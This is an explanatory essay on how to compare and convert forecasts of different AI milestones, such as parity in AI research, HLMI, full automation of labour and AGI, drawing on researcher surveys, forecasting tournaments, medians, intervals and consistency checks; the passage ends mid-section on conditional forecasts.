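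Some milestones are close enough together for these problems to be small. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation by then. He defines full automation here as the point when firing all the humans would slow research by only about 5%. AI could hardly reach full automation without also reaching parity, so his forecasts imply that if parity arrives by the end of 2028, there is about an 87% chance (26 divided by 30) that full automation does too. For 2028, a forecast of one can therefore serve as a rough substitute for a forecast of the other.

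### A gap in medians and a median interval

Greenblatt warns that the difference between the median dates for two milestones usually overstates the median time between them. His median dates for parity in AI research and top-expert-dominating AI are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years, conditional on parity arriving before 2035.

The reason is that forecasts of AI milestones have long right tails. A milestone can't arrive much sooner than the median, but it could arrive decades later. When the date of the second milestone depends on two waits, either of them could turn out to be very long, and this pushes the median of the total beyond the sum of the two medians. In Greenblatt's notation, where A and B are the years in which the milestones arrive,

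median(B) − median(A) > median(B − A)

Suppose, for example, that A has the same chance of arriving in each year until it arrives, and that the average wait for it is five years. The median wait is then about 3.5 years, because a few very long waits pull up the average. Suppose also that the wait from A to B has the same distribution and doesn't depend on when A arrives. B's median arrival is then about 8.4 years away, which is 4.9 years after A's, even though the median interval between them is only 3.5 years.

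Greenblatt's two numbers also differ partly because the 1.75-year figure applies only if parity arrives before 2035. The 3.5-year figure comes from medians that cover every possible date, including later ones. He expects longer intervals in those later cases, so including them would presumably raise the median interval.

The number of years to add depends on whether parity has happened. Greenblatt's current median for parity is early 2031, and adding 3.5 years gives his current median for top-expert-dominating AI, in the second half of 2034. Adding 1.75 years instead gives late 2032, which is about two years too early. But if parity did arrive in early 2031, he would presumably expect top-expert-dominating AI around late 2032, and adding 3.5 years would then give a date about two years too late.

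The gaps in the table of forecasters probably overstate the expected waits in the same way. Kokotajlo's medians for the coder and top-expert-dominating AI are about a year apart. Yet with his median settings the model takes only a year to get from the coder all the way to superintelligence, a more advanced milestone. (A run with median settings doesn't always match the median of many simulations, so this is only a rough check.)

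### Early arrival and short intervals

Greenblatt also warns that early arrival tends to go with short intervals. If AI research reached parity in mid-2028, he would expect a shorter wait for top-expert-dominating AI than if it reached parity later.

For example, suppose we want to convert a forecast for A into one for B, and two worlds are equally likely. In one, A arrives in 2028 and B follows a year later. In the other, A arrives in 2036 and B follows ten years later. The average interval is 5.5 years.

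| A arrives | True interval | B arrives | A plus 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | Mid-2033 |
| 2036 | 10 years | 2046 | Mid-2041 |

Adding the average interval gives a date for B that is 4.5 years too late in the fast world and 4.5 years too early in the slow one. It gives the correct average date for B, 2037.5, but in both worlds B arrives more than eight years from that date.

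The same thing happens when new evidence arrives. Suppose the fast world becomes 75% likely. The average date for A moves two years earlier, from 2032 to 2030, while the average date for B moves more than four years earlier, from mid-2037 to early 2033. A forecaster who moved both dates by two years would move B too little. On Metaculus in 2022, the more distant milestone moved by much more, which is at least consistent with this pattern. Kokotajlo's medians moved in parallel in early 2026, which doesn't fit it, although the changes were small and he gave only approximate dates.

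An interval that varies can still be useful if the forecaster knows how it varies. In the example, anyone who knows which interval goes with which date can convert perfectly as soon as A arrives. Halstead's adjustments preserve this kind of information. He thought the model was too confident that the coder would arrive by January 2030, so he cut the chance from 70% to 60%. He then reweighted the simulations to match his new forecast for the coder, instead of moving all the dates by the same number of years. Simulations with a late coder counted for more, and so did the takeoff dates in those simulations.

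The direction of the relationship between A's date and the wait for B matters as much as its strength. If a ten-year wait followed an early A in 2028, and a one-year wait followed a late A in 2036, B would arrive in 2038 or 2037. A forecaster could then date B almost exactly while being wrong about A by eight years, and news that A was coming sooner would be no reason to expect B sooner.

Kokotajlo suggests that if the coder milestone comes late, takeoff could be very fast because of the computing power built up by then. Greenblatt's expectations about computing power suggest the opposite. He expects its growth to start slowing within about three years as chip production or investment reaches its limits. If parity came after that, AI companies would have more computing power in total but would be adding to it more slowly.

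Both could be right about computing power, in which case the length of the interval would depend on whether the next stage of research mainly needs a large amount of it or rapid growth in it. A link between early arrival and short intervals seems more likely than not, because whatever makes AI research easy before parity will probably still help after it. But nobody has observed a takeoff, so the strength of that link is a matter of judgment.

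### What forecasters said about different definitions in 2022

The 2022 tournament asked the same groups about several milestones, which makes it possible to compare their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who discussed and revised their forecasts over four months. Afterwards, many of them answered a follow-up survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. It defined transformative AI by economic growth: in some year, world output has to exceed its previous record by more than 15%. Hadshar reports these answers from the survey:

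| Group | AGI by 2070 | Transformative AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| Domain experts | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 13% and of transformative AI by then at 3.8%, while the domain experts put them at 20% and 15%. The superforecasters therefore thought transformative AI was less than a third as likely as AGI, and the experts thought it was three quarters as likely. Using one group's ratio to convert the other group's AGI forecast into a forecast of transformative AI would give a badly wrong answer. The groups were much closer on AGI than on transformative AI, so most of their disagreement was apparently about what AGI would do to the economy.

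The answers about growth are stranger, because the last two columns define the same event in different words and the correct interval between them is zero. Only the deadlines differ. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the chance by 2100 must be at least as high, yet every group's median was lower. This could not have happened if each person had answered consistently. Perhaps the phrase "transformative AI" made people think of dramatic technology, while a question about growth made them think of past growth rates.

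During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. In the survey, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The deadline 20 years later should have raised the probability, but the change of definition lowered it by more.

The tournament and the survey also differed in other ways. About 30 superforecasters answered the tournament's question about Bostrom, while 78 answered the survey, which involved no reward for accuracy and no discussion. The pattern is the same when Hadshar uses only the tournament answers of people who later took the survey. ChatGPT came out in the survey's first month, but that would more likely have raised the forecasts than lowered them.

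Forecasts can differ more between groups of forecasters than between milestones. The tournament's question on "advanced AI" nearly matched the Metaculus question on general AI, but included the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge instead of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the Metaculus median at the time was 2040. That 20-year difference is larger than the 12 years between the Metaculus medians for weakly general and general AI.

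Two attempts to convert forecasts using models produced even larger differences. Hadshar describes how researchers put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's 2020 model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. The model gave about a 35% chance by 2070. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a similar exercise with a model from Epoch AI, which gave 53% for the superforecasters and 65% for the experts. Asked directly in the survey, the superforecasters had said 3.75% and the experts 16%.

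The superforecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent this time. They supplied only some of the inputs, and Cotra's model still used her own estimates of how much computing power AI would need. They might have expected that much computing power to become affordable but doubted that it would be enough. The models also estimate when AI will reach a technical capability, while the survey asked about economic growth, so the superforecasters might have expected the capability but doubted that the growth would follow. Someone who saw only the models' results would have thought the superforecasters considered transformative AI nine to fourteen times as likely as they said it was.

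## What the 69-year gap in the researcher surveys measures

Surveys of AI researchers show an inconsistency like the superforecasters', but larger. In 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years, although the two definitions describe nearly the same event. The gap can help convert one forecast into the other only if researchers expect about that long a wait between the two milestones. It could instead come from the wording of the questions.

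### Two questions for two groups

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts kept the invitation vague about the topic and paid respondents so that people with strong views would not dominate the sample. The respondents know the technology well but, Grace and colleagues warn, have no special skill at forecasting.

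Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain a gap of decades.

The HLMI question is about every task, while the FAOL question is about every occupation. Both include instructions to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

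The questions differ in two other ways. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when AI could take over four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they think would be among the last that AI could take over.

The surveys also use two answer formats. Half of the respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half give the probability that it will arrive within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three answers and then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can be far from the middle respondent's answer.

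### The gap in four surveys

A gap also appeared in the first survey, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the results, put HLMI 45 years away and FAOL 122 years away.

The fourth survey ran in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the medians were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, and the paper describes the reason for the gap as still unclear. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

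| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The last column divides the wait for FAOL by the wait for HLMI, both counted from the year of the survey. Across the three most recent surveys, this ratio changed much less than the gap did. Adding the 2023 gap to the 2024 HLMI median would have given 2111 for FAOL, which is 13 years too late. Multiplying the 2024 HLMI wait by the 2023 ratio would have given about 2094, which is four years too early. Using the previous survey's ratio in the same way would have predicted the 2023 FAOL median to within about three years.

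To guess the next survey's FAOL median from its HLMI median, it is therefore probably better to multiply than to add. But this is a pattern in three sets of answers, and the 2016 survey doesn't fit it. Even if we can predict researchers' answers, those answers may be wrong about AI.

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Distant dates tend to move more, but respondents apparently didn't reach their answers about "every task" by working through particular tasks.

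### The gap at other probabilities

The 69-year gap is between the years in which the two forecasts reach a probability of 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers and also gives the years in which the averaged curves reach 20% and 80%. The 10% and 50% dates below are from Grace and colleagues.

| Probability | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
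|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

Adamczewski's calculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, but this makes little difference. The gap of 733 years arises because a substantial minority of respondents gave FAOL a low probability even over very long periods, which keeps the average from reaching 80%. It does not reflect a considered view about the 29th century.

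The raw answers give a different set of gaps. These are the median answers from people who gave a number of years for each probability:

| Chance of having arrived | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 70 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 100 years |

The gap is now 50 years instead of 69 at 50% probability, and 35 years instead of 10 at 10% probability. The middle respondent in the HLMI group thought machines would almost certainly be able to do every task within 50 years, while the middle respondent in the FAOL group gave only a 10% chance that they could do every job within 40.

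The answers for the two milestones were even further apart among people who gave probabilities for fixed periods. Their median answer for HLMI was 50% within 40 years, while their median for FAOL was 10% within 50 years. These answers alone don't give a 50% date for FAOL, so they don't give a gap in years.

The answer format also matters when the milestone stays the same. The median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away when asked for a year and 40 years away when asked for a probability. With fitted curves, Grace and colleagues get 17 and 34 years. Respondents saw the same definition and were randomly assigned a format, so the difference must come from how the question was asked. It is much smaller than 69 years, but it shows that a change in wording can move these forecasts by about two decades.

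### Why HLMI should not come first

If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. HLMI then entails FAOL, so FAOL can't come later than HLMI and must be at least as likely by any given year.

The average survey forecasts instead put HLMI at a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL at less than 20%. Different people answered the two questions, so each respondent may have been consistent, but nobody could consistently hold both average forecasts. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it.

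The instruction about feasibility means that FAOL doesn't require deployment, although Sarma and colleagues write that it does. If it did, the 69 years would largely be a delay between inventing the machines and using them. Grace and colleagues think some respondents might still have taken FAOL to require adoption, based on tests before the survey in which AI Impacts had people talk through their thinking as they answered questions. If so, part of the gap is a forecast of deployment, but the results don't show how large that part is.

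### Other explanations

Grace and colleagues mention several other possible causes, and some of their own results help to test them.

One possibility is that people think of physical work when they imagine occupations but not when they imagine tasks. The jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated are evidence against this. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare got 56, management 49, and the arts, media and sport 39. If physical work were the main obstacle, one would expect plumbers and electricians near the top. (AI researchers may simply have overrated the difficulty of work like their own.)

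The assumption about disruption is also unlikely to explain much. Suppose the FAOL group agreed with the HLMI group about technology but also allowed for wars or other disasters that would halt progress. To reduce a 50% chance by 2047 to below 20%, they would have to think there was more than a 60% chance of such a disaster before then (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). Some of them may well think so, but probably not the group as a whole.

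The order of the questions may explain the gap better. Just before the FAOL question, respondents think about surgeons and name one of the hardest jobs to automate. The HLMI question mentions "every task" but doesn't ask for examples, so respondents can easily picture typical tasks and forget the hardest ones. One result suggests that they did. Respondents put solving a longstanding problem in mathematics, such as one with a Millennium Prize, 27 years away, but put HLMI, which should include that task, 24 years away. This suggests that the HLMI date is too early by the respondents' own standards, although the difference is small and the groups who answered the two questions only partly overlap.

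AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents to name the hardest task before they forecast when HLMI will arrive, and by asking others about FAOL without the questions on particular jobs. If the gap shrank a lot, question order would explain much of it.

### What a job might include besides its tasks

The gap might also reflect a real belief that an occupation involves more than a list of tasks. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. Someone who runs a clinic has to notice problems that nobody assigned to them, decide which ones matter and remember what they promised a patient last month. A machine might beat people at every task on the clinic's written list and still be unable to run it. The study of GitHub developers found a similar pattern on a small scale: AI greatly increased the amount of code but had much less effect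 on finished releases.

On this view, the FAOL group noticed a difficulty that the HLMI group missed. But deciding what to do next is also a task, so if machines can't do it, they can't do *every* task, and HLMI hasn't arrived either. The difficulty would then be a reason to move the HLMI date later, rather than keep it at 2047 and expect a 69-year wait for FAOL.

The gap can be a real interval only if the HLMI group had in mind an easier milestone than the one in the questionnaire, such as machines that can do any task once somebody has specified it. Years could pass between that and machines that can do whole jobs, but nobody knows how many respondents were thinking of the easier milestone.

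Another question in the survey addresses the wait between HLMI and FAOL more directly. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it is that, once HLMI exists, AI will become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. AI that good would presumably also meet the definition of FAOL, so the median answer implies that FAOL will probably follow HLMI within thirty years. If HLMI arrived in 2047, FAOL would probably arrive by 2077, almost forty years before the survey's FAOL median.

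The two results can both be true, because long tails can make the gap between two milestones' median dates much larger than the median wait between them. They still show that 69 years is a poor estimate of the wait after HLMI.

Adamczewski found that the FAOL group's probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The HLMI answers were less sharply split. Respondents may disagree strongly about when whole jobs will be automated, or they may have read the question in different ways. In either case, 2116 is better understood as an average of the two clusters than as what most respondents expect.

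### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers. He weights the two questions equally, although more people answered the one about HLMI, and takes the median probability for each year instead of the average. The combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

His main reason is that the definitions are so similar that, in principle, people should give the same forecast for both. He also worries about how others use the results. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported either date, with six giving only HLMI and one giving both. Publishing two dates had therefore not made readers more careful, since most repeated only the earlier one. He adds that Grace and colleagues already combine the two answer formats, which also produce very different dates, so anyone who objects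 to pooling on principle should object to that too.

Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement, and "very low" confidence that the median combines answers better than the average. He advises against quoting 2073 alone and prefers to say that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

Pooling is easier to defend here than for most pairs of milestones because, if HLMI entails FAOL and the definitions differ in little else, the pooled date at least refers to one event. But equal weights are only a reasonable default. The date should be later than 2073 if the HLMI group forgot about the hardest tasks, since its answers would then deserve less weight, and earlier if the FAOL group was forecasting adoption.

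### Using the survey dates

A forecaster with a date for HLMI should not add 69 years, or the 56 years from the newer survey, to get a date for FAOL. By the definitions, FAOL comes no later than HLMI, so a reader who finds both survey forecasts plausible has to revise at least one of them.

The gap is more useful as a measure of how much wording can matter. If similar groups of researchers can give dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event, a difference of ten or twenty years between surveys about loosely defined milestones is weak evidence that their respondents disagree. This applies less to questions that specify what counts as reaching the milestone. The two Metaculus questions on general AI list different tests, so a gap of a few years between them could easily reflect a real difference in when forecasters expect those tests to be passed.

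Changes in the answers to a single question are more reliable than differences between questions. AI Impacts has kept the wording of its HLMI question almost identical since 2016, so the shift in the forecast from 2060 to 2047 and then 2042 probably reflects a real change in what researchers expect, even if all three dates are too early.

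## Forecasting each milestone separately

Forecasters can avoid conversion by directly forecasting the event a decision depends on. They then need evidence about that event, but not an estimate of the time between it and another milestone.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) already asked experts about five scenarios of transformative AI instead of one. Some were close to AGI, and others were closer to a collection of narrow AI services. Experts gave the earliest and least uncertain dates for the less extreme, narrower scenarios. The paper argues that experts on narrow systems might be able to forecast these scenarios without imagining AI that improves itself or a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

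Choosing the right milestone to forecast matters most when the date is close. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that a new definition can double or triple a median of a few years. Suppose a government needs four years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. If the median is two years away under one definition and six under another, the agency would probably be ready in time for the second milestone but not the first. If the medians were 30 and 34 years away, the government could use either forecast.

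### Naming the event

Toner thinks people should stop using "AGI" in most forecasts. One common use of the term is to predict that the world will change in some fundamental way once AGI exists. She suggests naming the milestone that would bring the change, and explaining why it would. She gives four examples:

- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself
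- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its power and chips
- AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason, which should change how people treat it

Of these milestones, moral status is the hardest to forecast from another milestone's date. AI could automate all of AI research without anyone knowing whether it was conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. A separate forecast doesn't solve that problem, but it stops people from assuming that a date for AGI is also a date for moral status.

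Someone who forecasts when AI will become as adaptable as humans still has to forecast job losses separately, because such AI might cause them quickly, slowly or not at all. Toner also suggests describing vivid outcomes, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She prefers energy to economic measures because, as she understands it, some people who have thought hard about this expect huge changes that the usual economic figures might miss. Such an outcome is closer to what people care about, but by the time anyone could observe it, it would be too late to prepare.

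### Matching the target to the decision

Sarma and colleagues match several kinds of policy to different evidence. Security at an AI company depends on when a dangerous ability first exists. A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as the company has it, even if nobody outside can use it. The company therefore needs a forecast of when its own laboratory will have that specific ability. A forecast of AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it could be years too late, because that definition requires a commercial product within a price limit. Dangerous abilities may also arrive before AGI under any definition.

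Labour policy depends on what happens to jobs, wages and productivity. Sarma and colleagues think governments can often wait for such effects before responding, but must build the means to respond in advance. Better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up. If they take five years, the government needs to know the chance that large job losses will begin within five years. It can't get that from a median, because two forecasters could both give a median of 2045 while one gave a 5% chance by 2031 and the other 20%.

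Sarma and colleagues recommend steady research funding whatever the timeline, because stopping and restarting programmes is expensive. This seems right for the overall budget, but a funder choosing between projects needs a date. A ten-year study of how to supervise AI systems that do research is worth much less if AI is likely to automate AI research in four years. For that choice, a forecast of mass unemployment would be a poor substitute for a forecast of automated AI research.

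The choice of milestone can change what people recommend. Sarma and colleagues mention 2024 war games in which participants' policy advice varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Making a forecast checkable

Even a forecaster who has chosen a target may not have described it well enough for anyone to check the forecast. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to turn this into something that could turn out to be false. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

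- automate AI research fully, or very nearly
- do almost all the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not all at once

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Employees of AI companies should be able to judge the first fairly easily, while the others could take longer. Some of Anthropic's statements sounded more than 50% confident and others 25%, so he guessed that its confidence was about 50%. His own forecast, in late 2025, was about 6%.

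Greenblatt normally forecasts something more specific, such as full automation of AI research. But even narrow targets leave room for argument. FutureSearch (2026), a company that produces forecasts with AI, gave separate estimates in October 2026 for two milestones in the automation of AI research:

| Milestone | Probability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's "automated research intern", announced in September 2026, meets the strict definition of that milestone | 43% |
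| Google DeepMind reports before the end of 2027 that a model has crossed one of its thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research | About 31% |

The first estimate is about something OpenAI says it has already done. The uncertainty is mostly about whether the system is "autonomous" enough to count, so waiting for better AI wouldn't settle it. The second depends on what Google DeepMind chooses to report as well as on what its models can do. The company lists both thresholds as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Both estimates are useful to someone who cares about these events, but neither is the probability that AI will automate AI research by a given date.

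### Asking a panel what it will agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and superforecasters separate questions about many outcomes, including robotics, the economy and AI research. In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel forecast AGI, METR's time horizons and the overall impact of AI separately.

The AGI question is about when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so it doesn't need a test that everyone accepts today. It also depends less on one person's opinion than the 2022 tournament's question about whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

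But the wording means that panelists are forecasting each other's opinions. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will exist by 2050. If it does, she thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the panel will have agreed by then. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 5% chance that they will wrongly agree anyway. Her answer for 2050 should be

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44%

She thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2050, but her median answer to the question has to be later. A panelist who thought the others were too easily impressed might have to give a date earlier than when he expects AGI himself. The published median of 2050 is therefore a forecast of when the panel will be convinced, and the survey doesn't show how far that is from when panelists expect AGI to exist. The answer could also depend on who is on the panel decades from now.

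The panel's answers about AI's impact show why it is worth asking about impact separately. The institute uses a ten-level scale on which level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact will be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will be at level 10, for a total of 35% for level 9 or above. Their medians for the AGI question imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

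The experts apparently think AI is more likely to change society that much by 2040 than to reach AGI by then. Converting the AGI forecast by adding a few years for deployment would have given the opposite result. The comparison is rough, since one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, and the panel might be slow to agree that AGI exists. Still, the experts seem to expect that AI could transform society before it meets this definition of AGI.

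### Less evidence and no track record

The main drawback of separate forecasts is that each one needs its own evidence, and some milestones have very little. METR's note forecasts one specific milestone, 99% automation of AI research, but describes its inputs as basically educated guesses, taken from other timeline models and from asking around. A forecast made for one milestone can therefore still rely mostly on numbers that were estimated for something else.

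Nobody has a track record on the distant milestones either. Sarma and colleagues report that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions about AI timelines and found that expert forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

Forecasters can build a track record on nearer milestones. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away. They also describe an earlier experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

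Feedback on a forecast can come within weeks. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

This is evidence that the experts were too cautious about time horizons. It is weaker evidence that they are too cautious about AGI, because someone can be wrong about how quickly AI will improve at software tasks and right about how long robots or company reorganisations will take. Using forecasters' records on near milestones to decide whom to trust on distant ones also assumes that the two are related, so separate forecasts don't entirely avoid the problem of conversion.

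### Answers that contradict each other

People who forecast milestones one at a time can easily give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a forecaster says that by 2030, AI research has a 20% chance of reaching parity and a 30% chance of reaching supremacy, the point at which removing the humans would speed it up. Supremacy entails parity, so it can't be more likely than parity.

A bettor could make money from this mistake. She buys a 20-cent ticket from the forecaster that pays a dollar if parity arrives by 2030. She also sells the forecaster a 30-cent ticket that pays a dollar if supremacy arrives by then, which leaves her 10 cents ahead before either bet is settled.

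| By 2030 | She receives for parity | She pays for supremacy | Her total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arrives | Nothing | Nothing | $0.10 |
| Only parity arrives | $1 | Nothing | $1.10 |
| Both arrive | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |

She profits in every possible case. The forecaster has to raise the first probability, lower the second, or do both, but the check doesn't show which. Forecasts of 1% for both milestones, or 99% for both, would also pass the check.

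Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how serious a contradiction is. Their bettor trades with a market maker who quotes the forecaster's probabilities and adjusts the prices as people trade. If the harder milestone has probability p and the easier one has a lower probability q, the guaranteed profit works out as

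V = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A score of 0.01 is about as bad as giving two opposing candidates a combined 110% chance of winning an election. The example above scores 0.013, so it fails.

The same measure works on real surveys. In the 2022 tournament's follow-up survey, the domain experts' median forecasts were 15% for transformative AI by 2070 but only 5% for the growth that defines it by 2100. These contradictory forecasts score 0.03, a clear failure. The superforecasters' medians of 3.8% and 3% score only 0.0005, which could easily be noise.

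Contradictions between forecasts are some evidence of inaccuracy, at least when the forecaster is an AI. Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of consistency check on language models from 2024 and compared the results with the models' accuracy in predicting events that had since happened. More consistent models were generally more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, but other checks were of little use for judging accuracy.

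But making a model more consistent did not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until they were consistent with one another. It did better on the consistency checks they had used to adjust it, but not on other checks or at predicting events. Consistency is probably more a sign of good forecasting than a cause. The questions they scored for accuracy resolved within months, so the correlation between consistency and accuracy may not hold for people forecasting events decades away.

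Answers can also fit badly together without breaking any rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, which is about one doubling every seven months. But the median date for 8 hours was 2030, so each later doubling would take two and a half to three years. The most likely explanation seems to be that many of the experts didn't compare their answers, though progress could slow down that much, and the two medians may come from different people. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028, fit together better.

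### Intervals that forecasters don't state

One objection is that separate forecasts may not be independent. Cotra dates parity in AI research by adding "another couple of years" to her date for adequacy, and puts supremacy up to a year after parity. FutureSearch slightly adjusted its estimate for OpenAI's research intern based on its forecasts for related milestones. If forecasters get their later dates by adding intervals to their earlier ones, they are still converting one forecast into another, and readers can't see the intervals.

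Greenblatt's forecasts in late 2025 show how this can happen. He said that if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers about three times as fast and usually completing tasks that take several weeks, he would give full automation of AI research a 20% chance of arriving by early 2027 and powerful AI a 15% chance. Powerful AI, as he defines it, includes full automation of AI research, so his forecasts imply a 75% chance (15 divided by 20) that powerful AI would also arrive by early 2027 if full automation did. He added that he had thought less about powerful AI, so the second forecast probably relied on the first.

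Several forecasts from one person are not independent pieces of evidence. If Cotra is wrong about how soon parity will follow adequacy, her dates for everything after parity will probably be wrong as well. Forecasting each milestone separately can still be better than converting, because forecasters who work out their own intervals between milestones can change them when the first date changes, and can use evidence that affects only the later milestone. Lifland did this when he forecast a later date for the automated coder, and an earlier one for AGI, than his model's dates.

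Forecasters can solve much of the problem by stating how much time they expect between milestones. In the same Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering is fully automated, and explains why it could also come quickly. A reader who disagrees with that interval can change it and still accept his date for automated engineering.

It also helps to ask what news would change the forecast for one milestone but not the other. A cheap robot hand that lasted for years should bring forward the date for self-sufficient AI but hardly change the date for automated AI research. A forecaster who can't think of any such news for a pair of milestones has probably forecast only one of them and assumed an interval between the two.

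## Conditional forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't want to commit to an interval can instead state how likely milestone B is if A has arrived by a certain year, and how likely B is if A hasn't. Suppose she gives A a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. She gives B a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if A has arrived by 2030, and a 10% chance if it hasn't. Her overall probability for B by 2035 is then

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%

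A reader who gives A a 70% chance can use his own number for A and keep her other two:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%

The calculation gives a forecast for B without requiring an estimate of the number of years between the two milestones. The 10% also covers cases that a fixed interval leaves out. B might arrive without A, as transformative AI might arrive through many narrow systems, or A might come in 2031 and B soon afterwards.

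The two conditional probabilities limit how much the reader's forecast for A can change his forecast for B. If he were certain that A would arrive by 2030, he would give B 50%, and if he were certain that it wouldn't, he would give B 10%. Each extra 10 points for A adds 4 points to B. If the forecaster had given 30% and 28% instead, the reader could have ignored A. The difference between the two conditional probabilities is therefore a rough measure of how commensurable the milestones are.

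Someone who expects milestone B to follow milestone A quickly if A arrives early can give a separate probability for B for each year in which A might arrive.

### Why the reader disagrees about A

The step from 26% to 38% assumes that whatever raised the reader's estimate of A affects B only through A. This is reasonable if he has news about A itself, such as a reliable leak that a company's unreleased system probably meets the definition. The assumption fails if he has other reasons for his 70%.

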